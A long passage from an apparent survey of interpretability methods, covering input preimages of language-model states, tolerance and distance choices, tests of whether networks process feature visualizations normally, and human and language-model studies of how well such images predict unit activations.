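These results matter for privacy, because anyone who stores a model's states is in effect storing the text. But an exact match explains almost nothing about a state. The search returns the prompt that the researcher started with, whether the state comes from an early layer or a late one, and whatever the model did with the text in between. Nikolaou and colleagues see the result as a sound basis for interpretability, because if a method fails to find some information, the reason can't be that the state lacks it. However, a state can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, the number 7.0710678 is enough to identify the pair (0, 5) in the √2 layer, but a later layer's output might depend only on whether the number is greater than 6.

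For language models, then, only inputs that match approximately can be informative. The √2 layer gives 7 for the pair (7, 0) and about 7.07 for (0, 5), so the two pairs match within a tolerance of 0.1 but not 0.01. What a researcher learns from the preimage depends on this tolerance and on how they measure distance.

### Sampling texts that almost match

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the preimage of a state z with tolerance ε as

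{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where f(x) is the state that the input x produces and D is a measure of distance. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so they train a second network to write texts that should produce a given state. They add noise to the state and make the second network's choices more random, since it would otherwise tend to reproduce the original. They then run every text through the model under study and measure how close it comes.

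This last step ensures that every text they count as a match really is one, but the second network may still miss whole groups of matches. If it happened to write only sentences about John, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the state records the name. Huang and colleagues checked for missed matches by listing the possible inputs in one of their studies. They also wrote texts that would contradict their conclusions if they matched, and none of them matched.

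In one study, they trained a small model to count letters. It received strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and had to answer 8, the number of times that v appears before the bar. They set the tolerance at 10% of the length of the state, treating the state as an arrow. For one string in which g appeared three times, they looked at the matches at three successive points in the model:

| Point in the model | Letter in the matching strings | Count in the matching strings |
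|---|---|---|
| At the letter after the bar, before the first layer's second half | Always g | Usually 3, but some strings with 4 were very close |
| At the same letter, after the first layer's second half | Always g | Always 3 |
| At the colon, in the next layer | Various, such as c or m | Always 3 |

The model first represents the count more precisely, then discards most of the information about the letter, which is no longer needed. An intervention on the model supported this account. A single matching string could not have suggested it, because the evidence is in how the matching strings differ.

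They found a layer similar to the one in the worked example in a model that adds three-digit numbers. At one point in the model, the matching inputs contained pairs of digits such as 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 5 and 4, so the state recorded a sum of 9 but not the digits. In other cases, the model kept the two digits separate, although only their sum matters for the answer.

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, developed a more efficient version and a way to score what it finds. Instead of a strict boundary, they allow matches to count for less as they get further away. The probability of drawing an input x, given a state z, is

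P(x; z) ∝ k(D(f(x), z) / ε)

where k is a function that falls as the distance grows. InversionView's strict boundary is the special case in which k is 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside it.

The researcher then chooses a property of the input, such as the name of a person in it, and calculates the feature consistency rate. This is the probability that an input sampled this way has the same value of that property as the original, averaged over many originals. If eight of ten sampled sentences contain the same name as the original, the rate for that original is 80%.

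Luo and colleagues applied this to unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and GPT-2 Small should fill in Mary's name. They measured the rate at the last word for each of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position to another. The rate for John's name was highest in heads from around layers 7 and 8, and the rate for Mary's name in layers 9 to 11. Earlier researchers had already linked the five heads with the highest rates for Mary's name to moving or suppressing that name. With the new method, 3.5% of samples fell outside the tolerance, compared with 10.2% for InversionView.

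The rate of agreement can be high even if the state contains no information about the property. If 90% of the allowed sentences are in the past tense, two sentences drawn at random agree about tense 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for sentences drawn without regard to the state.

The allowed inputs also limit what the method can discover. Luo and colleagues built their sentences from templates in which only the names, places and objects change, so the samples couldn't show whether a head also responds to, say, the language of the sentence. They report that the method works reliably only for inputs tens of tokens long.

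### Who chooses the tolerance

The researcher chooses how close two states must be to count as the same, and this choice can determine the conclusion. Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "John is a doctor." Suppose other sentences produce states at these invented distances from that sentence's state: "John was a doctor" at 0.03, "Mary is a doctor" at 0.08, "Mary is a nurse" at 0.15 and "John hates apples" at 0.60.

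| Tolerance | Sentences that match | What the matches have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Only the original | Everything |
| 0.05 | Also "John was a doctor" | John, and being a doctor |
| 0.10 | Also "Mary is a doctor" | Being a doctor |
| 0.20 | Also "Mary is a nurse" | Working in medicine |
| 0.70 | Also "John hates apples" | Being about a person |

Each row is correct for its own tolerance, so the claim "the state represents being a doctor" is incomplete without a tolerance. Huang and colleagues report that they tried different values and settled on ones that let them read coherent concepts from the matches. This is a sensible way to look for hypotheses, but it weakens the result as evidence because they were hoping to find coherent concepts. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing the tolerance on some inputs and testing the conclusion on others, or by reporting how the conclusion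 changes across a range of tolerances, as in the table.

A distance of 0.1 also means little on its own. Ono and colleagues use a scale that is easier to interpret, where 1 is the typical difference between unrelated images. Feather and colleagues' comparison with random pairs of natural examples serves the same purpose. Both methods can show that a match is much closer than chance, but not that the remaining difference is too small to matter.

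### Whether close activations are close for the model

Luo and colleagues argue that nearby states are "functionally equivalent from the network's perspective", because later layers are continuous functions of earlier ones. Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the state causes only a small change in the output, but the researcher's tolerance may not be small enough.

Suppose the layer in the worked example feeds into a unit that outputs 100 × h₂. Moving from the state (3, 0) to (3, 0.1) changes the state by only 0.1 but raises the output from 0 to 10. Moving from (3, 0) to (8, 0) changes the state by 5 and leaves the output at 0. A search that used a small cutoff on ordinary distance would therefore include (3, 0.1), which changes the output, and exclude (8, 0), which doesn't.

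The choice of measure can also hide differences. For GPT-2 Small, both InversionView and InverseScope use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two states and ignores their lengths, so it treats (3, 0) and (30, 0) as identical. Huang and colleagues found similar results with ordinary distance in that study, which suggests that ignoring length mattered little there. They also acknowledge that treating every dimension of a state equally may not be best.

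This problem occurred in their letter-counting model. Halfway through the first layer, some strings with four g's were closer to the original than a string with three. The model's next step separated three from four, so the state must already have contained the difference in a form that the model could use. Someone who looked only at the state before that step might have concluded that it didn't clearly distinguish the two counts.

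An exact match in an image classifier doesn't have this problem, because if two images give exactly the same state at a layer that all the information has to pass through, every later layer must also give the same result. With approximate matches, a researcher has to check this by running each sampled input through the rest of the model and comparing the later states and the final output with the original's. The strings with four g's would fail this check one step later.

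## Checking that the model handles the generated input normally

Running a matched input through the rest of the model tests what happens after the chosen layer, but the earlier layers may also have processed the input in an unusual way. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs might respond to a generated image because of fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. We would then learn little from the image about how the unit handles feathers. Geirhos and colleagues designed a test for this problem and proved some limits on what can be learned from inputs that push a unit's activation to its extremes.

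### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test assumes that images of the same kind produce some of the same activations. Most photographs of cats show paws, so if a network has a unit that responds to paws, most of these photographs should activate it. An image that a search generates for the "cat" category should also activate that unit if the image is to explain how the network recognizes cats.

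Geirhos and colleagues ran the test on the classifier InceptionV1. They generated images for units in its last layer, where each unit gives the score for one category, so there was no doubt about which photographs to use for comparison. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose ten categories at random and generate ten images for each.
2. Run these images and a standard set of photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies.
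3. At each of 138 layers and sublayers, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs from the same category, for two photographs from different categories, and for a photograph and a generated image from the same category.
4. Rescale the results so that 0 is the average for photographs from different categories and 1 is the average for photographs from the same category.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and compares the two orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In an invented example, the average correlation at some layer is 0.30 for two cat photographs, 0.20 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.21 for a cat photograph and a generated cat. The rescaled score for the generated cat is then (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. They used a sample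 of image pairs because comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years.

The generated images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. At many of these layers, a generated image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image might have unusual edges or colours, which affect the earliest layers. But they expected more similarity in the later layers, which respond to parts of objects and other complex patterns. The rise in similarity near the end is also weaker evidence of normal processing than it looks, because the image was optimised to activate a unit in the last layer and could have produced similar activations there through different processing in earlier layers.

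This result weakens the argument that a search separates the causes of an activation from what merely accompanies them. The search does find a cause of the activation, but it may not be what causes the activation in photographs.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the generated images fail the test. Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other sets of photographs. One had the same categories as the original set but was harder for standard classifiers, and the other contained only things outside the network's categories. In both sets, photographs of the same kind of thing still had much more similar activations than a generated image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. The generated images may be far stranger than either set, but that would be another reason not to treat them as a guide to ordinary processing.

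The test covered only the output units of one network and one way of generating images. For a channel in the middle of a network, such as the one that seemed to detect dogs' heads, the researcher has no category to use for choosing photographs. The test also compares whole layers. Suppose the "cat" unit depends on only 10 of the 1,000 units in an earlier layer. A generated cat might activate those 10 just as a photograph does, but have no sofa or grass behind it to activate the others. The layer would get a low score even though the units that affect the "cat" unit responded normally. Giving more weight to units that affect the target would make the test fairer.

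ResNet50 shows signs of the same problem. Görgün and colleagues generated images for its categories with an older method that adjusts waves instead of pixels. The search maximized the intended category's score, but ResNet50 put only 21.3% of the images in that category because other categories could score even higher. Just before the last layer, such images for five dog breeds all landed in nearly the same place, far from any photograph. Images from their own method landed among photographs of the right breed, but that method matches the activations of photographs, so it produces this similarity by design.

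### Why an image can pass and still mislead

Suppose every cow in the training photographs is standing on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic generated image of a cow in a field would pass the test, because it would activate the same units as photographs of cows in fields. People would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues use this example to explain why passing is necessary but not sufficient. They compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out a problem that only a blood test would detect.

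*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that does pass. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and searches for the image x that maximizes

f(x) − λ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖

where f(x) is the unit's activation and Φ(x) lists the activations at an early layer. The second term keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. Ordinary feature visualizations failed the test again, but on average the new images resembled photographs of the category even more than those photographs resembled each other. The method's starting point and penalty both favour this result, so it is weaker evidence than a pass by an image that started from noise.

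The method can also mislead people. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized the "school bus" score, it added bus-like features to the picture. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly think that the network had found something like a bus in the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation* warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

A model may not handle a generated input normally even if the input looks natural. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used image generators to make a counterpart for each of several hundred photographs of scenes, with the same type of scene and the same objects. They linked units near the end of a classifier to objects in each photograph, then compared those units' activations on the photograph and its counterpart. The photograph gave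 the higher activation in 65.7% of comparisons when the generator worked from a list of objects, and in 74.0% when it also started from the photograph.

Among units that had responded strongly to the photograph, the figures were 95.9% and 92.4%. These are probably too high, because a unit chosen for its strong response to one image will usually respond less to any other, even another photograph. The lower figures still suggest that people can't tell by looking whether a network will handle an image normally.

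### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Even an image that the network handles normally shows the unit's response to only one input. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked how much someone could learn from a perfect search, which finds the inputs that give a unit's lowest and highest activations and reports both values. The person may then use any method to predict the unit's activation for a new input.

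One method is to ignore the inputs and always predict the midpoint between the two activations. If activations range from 0 to 1, this prediction is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller error for every unit, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its activation only rises.

To see why, let x be the fraction of a dog's snout that is visible in an image. Suppose the activations of two units both increase with x, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The early unit's activation reaches 0.98 by x = 0.02 and then rises slowly to 1. The late unit's activation rises slowly to 0.02 by x = 0.98 and then quickly to 1.

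| Fraction of snout visible | Early unit | Late unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect search gives the same result for both units: no snout produces the lowest activation, and a whole snout produces the highest. But when half the snout is visible, the early unit's activation is 0.99 and the late unit's is 0.01. Someone who predicts 0.9 without knowing which unit it is will be wrong by 0.09 if it is early and by 0.89 if it is late. Predicting 0.5 limits the error to 0.49 either way, and no other number does better. We therefore can't tell from the images whether the activation at half a snout is closer to its highest or lowest value. If both activations rose more steeply, the unavoidable error could get as close to 0.5 as we like.

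Very small networks can compute functions like these. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) reaches 1 when x = 0.5 and stays there, while 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) starts to rise only at that point. Knowing that someone trained the network to fit data doesn't help by itself, because each function is the best fit for some dataset.

### Which units the extremes describe

Geirhos and colleagues considered ten kinds of prior knowledge about a unit. In the table, "no" means that the extremes give no guarantee, though a person may still guess correctly.

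| What we already know about the unit | Can we predict its activation to within any chosen error? | Can we tell whether it is closer to its highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network trained to fit data | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
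| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

Limiting the slope helps because it rules out sudden jumps. Suppose again that the activation goes from 0 to 1 as x does. If the slope can never exceed 1.2, the activation at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6, but if the slope can reach 2, the activation there could be anything from 0 to 1. Convexity rules out any activation above the straight line between the two extremes, but the largest error can still be a quarter of the range or more.

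The result for straight-line functions may seem surprising, since these are so simple. Take the image of two pixels again, with brightness p on the left and q on the right, and these two units:

- 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q)
- 0.1p + 0.9(1 − q)

Both activate most when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and least when the colours are reversed. For an all-white image, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The search pushes every pixel to the end of its range, which hides how much each one matters. A penalty on large inputs could help, because the best input would then be proportional to the weights.

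According to Geirhos and colleagues, similar results hold for the photographs that activate a unit most. These photographs pass the layer test, since the network processes them as it does other photographs, but a unit's five or ten highest responses are still little guide to its other responses. The theory is therefore a reason not to rely on strong responses alone, whether the images are real or generated. Someone with access to a network can also alter its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged, which matters when outsiders audit the network.

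### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The theorems show that misleading units are possible, but not that they are common. If nine in ten units with a particular visualization are like the early unit, someone who predicts a high activation whenever half the snout is visible will be right nine times in ten, which is consistent with the theorems. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but reply that training could easily produce their counterexamples because the functions are so simple. They leave open how often it does.

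People who look at these images also know something about real networks, and may have learned which kinds of units tend to produce which kinds of pictures. In some experiments, people who saw visualizations did better than chance at predicting which of two photographs would activate a unit. This is consistent with the theorems, because a person's expectations can happen to fit a particular unit. But the person can't tell from the visualization alone whether their expectations fit, and a correct prediction depends partly on what they already knew.

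Another reply is that we should expect an extreme input to take an unusual path through the model. One of Bladon and Bent's generated images activated the face area far more than a photograph did, and they regard it as a super-stimulus rather than a typical face. In their view, the high activation doesn't mean that the model treats the image as a face in the everyday sense.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that an image can show what a unit prefers, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the image shows how the network processes photographs. Bladon and Bent could also check their images against decades of research on the brain, but usually nothing comparable exists for a unit that nobody has studied.

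### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploratory work, where an image suggests a hypothesis, but not for confirmatory work, where the image counts as evidence for the hypothesis. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

For example, the picture of a dog's head might make a researcher wonder whether the channel needs a snout in the image to respond. The researcher can test this by covering the snouts in some photographs, so the question is useful even if the network processed the picture abnormally. Presenting the picture itself as proof would be confirmatory use. The search would probably have added a snout even if it only slightly strengthened the channel's response.

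Misleading pictures are also a problem in exploratory work, because researchers can test only some of their ideas and the pictures may lead them to test the wrong ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise researchers to combine visualizations with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, and to run the layer test on any new way of generating images.

### Matching a whole state

The theorems are about the extremes of a single unit, so they don't apply directly to an input that matches a whole internal state produced by an ordinary input. An exact match normally determines what the later layers do as well. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that when the match is only close, each later step still receives a similar state, which tends to keep the rest of the calculation close to the original.

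Matching a state at one layer does not guarantee similarity in the earlier layers. Suppose an early layer outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the next layer adds them. The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give 3 in the second layer, but each activates a different unit in the first. A researcher who matches a state at the tenth layer should therefore run the layer test on the nine layers before it, since similarity in the later layers mostly follows from the match.

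Many image metamers would probably fail this check. A late-layer metamer that looks like noise, as many of Feather and colleagues' did, probably didn't produce the same early-layer states as the original photograph.

The reasoning behind the theorems does apply to matching, because agreement on a few inputs doesn't determine behavior on others. The two small layers, for example, both output 3 for the same inputs but differed on others. A match is good evidence that the layer ignores the differences between two particular inputs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how the layer handles a third.

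In language models, an input that exactly reproduces the internal state is almost surely the original prompt, which the model handles normally. Many researchers have searched for prompts that only give similar outputs, and these are often gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, started with natural prompts such as "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." For that prompt, the search produced a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". A simple classifier using a small number of activations could distinguish the natural prompts from the optimized ones with high accuracy, but it did little better than chance at distinguishing two sets of natural prompts.

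Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive activations to zero. If only the gibberish prompts had relied on them, this should have changed the model's predictions for those prompts much more than for the others. In most layers, the effect was about the same for both kinds of prompt. This is a reason to be cautious about the layer test, because an easily detected difference in activations may not show that the model produces its answer differently.

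In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found larger differences in two models that answered factual questions. The overlap between the units that two prompts activated, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different types, such as one written by a person and one generated by a program. Human-written prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, but this relationship was weak or absent when a human-written prompt was compared with a generated one.

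*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence that the routes can converge. It decoded the internal states produced by scrambled text into words, and found that the model had put some of the keywords back into their natural order. Activations in InceptionV1 also became more similar in the later layers, so a researcher who compares only those layers could easily miss an unusual route through the earlier ones.

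## Testing whether people predict the model better

If a generated image helps people understand a unit, those who have seen it should predict the unit's responses to new images better than those who haven't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying AI systems' inner workings, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between two probabilities:

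P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people predict the model correctly 60% of the time without the image and 70% with it, the image improves their accuracy by 10 percentage points. The image should also help more than ordinary photographs that activate the unit, because photographs are easier to obtain and supporters of generated images say that the search that produces them separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies those causes.

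### Generated images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. For each InceptionV1 channel tested, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either all photographs or all generated with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, and chose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

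The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples.

| Examples | Accuracy with generated images | Accuracy with photographs |
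|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | About 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

People with experience of image networks did no better than people without it. Photographs also helped people predict better than generated images did for channels that the researchers had picked because their generated images were easy to interpret.

The generated images clearly helped, but photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues because they had included photographs only as a simple baseline. One objection is that the test favours photographs because its questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks handle natural inputs. That is a good reason to ask about photographs, but participants may still have matched the photographs by general resemblance. Geirhos and colleagues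 suggest that the unusual processing they found for generated images may also explain the result.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People can often choose the right photograph without knowing what causes the activation. Someone who picks out another boat on water will be right whether the unit responds to hulls or to water. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect the activation, which is closer to what the interventionist account requires.

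They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square in each of two copies. In one copy, they put the square where it reduced the activation most. In the other, they put it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Five groups of 50 people saw different examples:

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | 68% |
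| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and generated images, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

Only the group without examples differed significantly from the others. That group did better than chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63% accuracy, and so did choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. People shown generated images therefore scored only about 5 points higher than a rule that uses no information about the channel.

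Carelessness among participants doesn't explain the small gain, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. The test should have suited generated images especially well, since they are supposed to isolate causes. The result is therefore good evidence against their having a large advantage over photographs, though the test covered only one network, one generating method and one size of square. A square may also hide several things at once, such as a snout and both eyes.

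*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced the MACO method, used a similar test for newer kinds of generated image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the kind of visualization significantly affected how often the 174 participants chose correctly. All the examples in this test were generated images, so it doesn't show whether newer methods beat photographs. The units were also outputs for whole categories, so someone who recognized the category in the generated image could guess that covering the object would matter. Making such a guess is harder for a channel in the middle of a network.

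### Larger and newer image networks

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit could respond to fewer unrelated things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by repeating the choice between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

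With photographs as examples, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest of the nine. Photographs helped more than generated images in every comparison. Adversarial training made one network's generated images more helpful, but photographs still helped much more.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of from the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated images. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so people had learned little about the unit's behaviour outside its extremes. This fits the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues.

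Testing people is slow and expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces them with a program that measures how similar two images look. In an invented example, one new photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.4 and 0.35. The differences are 0.3 and 0.05, so the program ranks the first photograph higher.

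The program's scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that people should find especially easy or hard, and an experiment with 236 participants confirmed the predictions. They then used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, with photographs as examples. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. This is fairly strong evidence that greater size and accuracy don't make individual units easier to interpret in this sense.

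The program's results also raise a doubt about the test. The program has no information about how the network works, yet it does well on mostly the same units as people do. A person could therefore do well by matching pictures, without working out which property the unit responds to.

### Getting the answer without the explanation

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found another way participants can beat chance without understanding the unit. It replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, an image transformer, instead of the expected 50%. They could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

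This shortcut makes comparisons between networks less reliable. ResNet50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80% in the earlier study, but subtracting the new baselines reverses their order. The shortcut doesn't fully explain why photographs worked better than generated images, because they also worked better when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a unit would respond in a new photograph, or to describe in words what it responds to. They analysed responses from 377 participants on six image transformers. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a network trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80.

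People were most confident about the units of DINOv2, although that network had the lowest clicking score, so feeling that one understands a unit is weak evidence that one does. The participants saw a generated image, nine photographs and maps of where the unit responded, so the results don't show how much the generated image contributed.

Tests of written descriptions can have similar flaws. In one common test, a language model reads a description of what a unit responds to, then judges whether the marked words in a text fit that description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website about the units of language models. The language models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on fitting and non-fitting texts, was 83.8%. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marked words reached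 96.9%.

The rule worked because the software that built the test usually marked more words in the non-fitting texts, though the rule needed to know how many words the software marked in those texts. On other texts without these clues, Chen found that one scoring program's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it read the real descriptions and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. Shuffling is a useful control for generated images too, because an image made for a different unit shouldn't improve predictions.

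### Language models as readers

Researchers now often ask a language model to make the predictions instead of a person. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) reports a small comparison in which 16 people and a language model described two units of an image network from examples, then predicted the units' activations on other images. The language model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.66 and 0.88, compared with averages of 0.51 and 0.63 for people. The language model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. A language model's success is therefore weak evidence that a person would succeed with the same explanation.

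In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) directly tested generated images, using a model as the reader. They took a photograph's activations in a network, raised or lowered them along one direction, and used a trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. In one example, photographs suggested that a direction was related to pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the activation made the tail whiter, which made the other interpretations less plausible.

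GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, then predicted which of two new photographs would give the higher activation. The two photographs looked similar to the network overall but gave very different activations, so matching by general resemblance should have helped less than in the older tests. These are the results for DINOv3:

| What the model received | Accuracy on bird photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection |
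|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and generated images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of photograph and generated images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Gu and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and network. Adding weakly activating photographs to strongly activating ones always improved accuracy more than adding generated images did. Adding generated images to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by at most 1.8 points. This is some of the best evidence that generated images can add information that photographs lack, but the gain is small and the researchers did not test generated images alone. In a separate check, the intervention changed the activation in the intended direction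 only 64.4% of the time, so some of the images may be misleading.

Other recent studies measure whether people can tell what the images show, not whether the images help them predict the model. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge how well generated images matched a word or a set of photographs, and to describe some of the images. Zhou and colleagues also had raters write descriptions. People could agree that an image shows a mushroom and still be wrong about how the unit responds to mushrooms.

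### What better predictions leave open

People may predict a unit's responses well without knowing its mechanism. For example, the dog's-head channel may need both a snout and eyes, or it may respond to either. In both cases, someone who has seen the generated image will correctly expect a stronger response to a spaniel than to a teapot. They will also be right in both cases if they predict that covering the snout lowers the activation more than covering the grass. Asking how much the activation falls would distinguish the two cases, because covering the snout reduces it to zero only if the channel needs both features.

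Failure is just as hard to interpret, since an explanation can be true but difficult to use. If people given a complete list of a network's weights predicted its behavior no better than chance, the list would still be accurate but would have given them no understanding they could use.

Generated images could also help a great deal for some units without raising the average much. If they raised accuracy from 60% to 100% for one unit in five and made no difference for the rest, the average would rise to 68%, the same figure as in the occlusion test. Zimmermann and colleagues found large differences between units, from one below chance to a few with high accuracy. But for most units, accuracy was similar whichever examples people saw, so some units seem easier in general rather than especially suited to generated images.

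### A protocol for testing a generated input

The following protocol avoids most of these problems:

1. Choose the units at random before looking at their generated images, and report the results for each unit as well as the average.
2. Use new inputs that played no part in generating the images or choosing the examples. Include moderate activations, and pair inputs that look similar overall but activate the unit differently.
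3. Measure a baseline with people who see no examples and others who see images generated for a different unit. Also try simple rules, such as always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible.
4. Show another group the same number of ordinary photographs, including weakly activating ones if the generated set has them. A further group can see both kinds, to test whether generated images add anything to photographs.
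5. Ask people to predict the effect of a change, including its size. For the dog's-head channel, they could say whether covering the snout will leave the activation unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero.

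## Turning the generated input into a claim and testing it by intervention

To test what a picture suggests about a unit, a researcher first has to state the suggestion in words. For the dog's-head channel, the claim might be that it responds strongly to any dog's head with a visible snout and eyes, whatever the background. The researcher can then generate new inputs from this claim and measure how the channel responds.

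The new inputs should be made from the words of the claim alone, because those words leave out fine patterns that people can't see in the original picture. If the new pictures also activate the channel, those patterns are probably not why the original did. Some of the new inputs should be near misses, which lack something the claim treats as necessary but otherwise resemble the inputs that should work.

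| New input | Expected activation | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of several breeds, facing different ways | High | The channel depends on a detail of the original picture |
| A dog with a ball hiding its snout | Low | Eyes are enough |
| A cat's face | Low | The channel responds to animal faces in general |
| A mop | Low | A furry texture is enough |
| Grass without a dog | Low | The background matters |

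### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Without near misses, a description can pass even if it leaves out much of what activates the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. Suppose six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the unit. The overlap in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

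| Description | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Activating pictures that fit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |

If a researcher generated pictures only from the word "dog", all of them would activate the unit, and the researcher could miss that the description is too narrow. A picture of a cat reveals this because it also activates the unit. If the researcher instead looked only at pictures that activate the unit, "animal" would fit all of them. A picture of a bear or a flamingo would show that "animal" is too broad, because it doesn't activate the unit.

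Many published scores for descriptions have the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether each score fell. Only five, including the overlap score and ordinary correlation, passed both tests.

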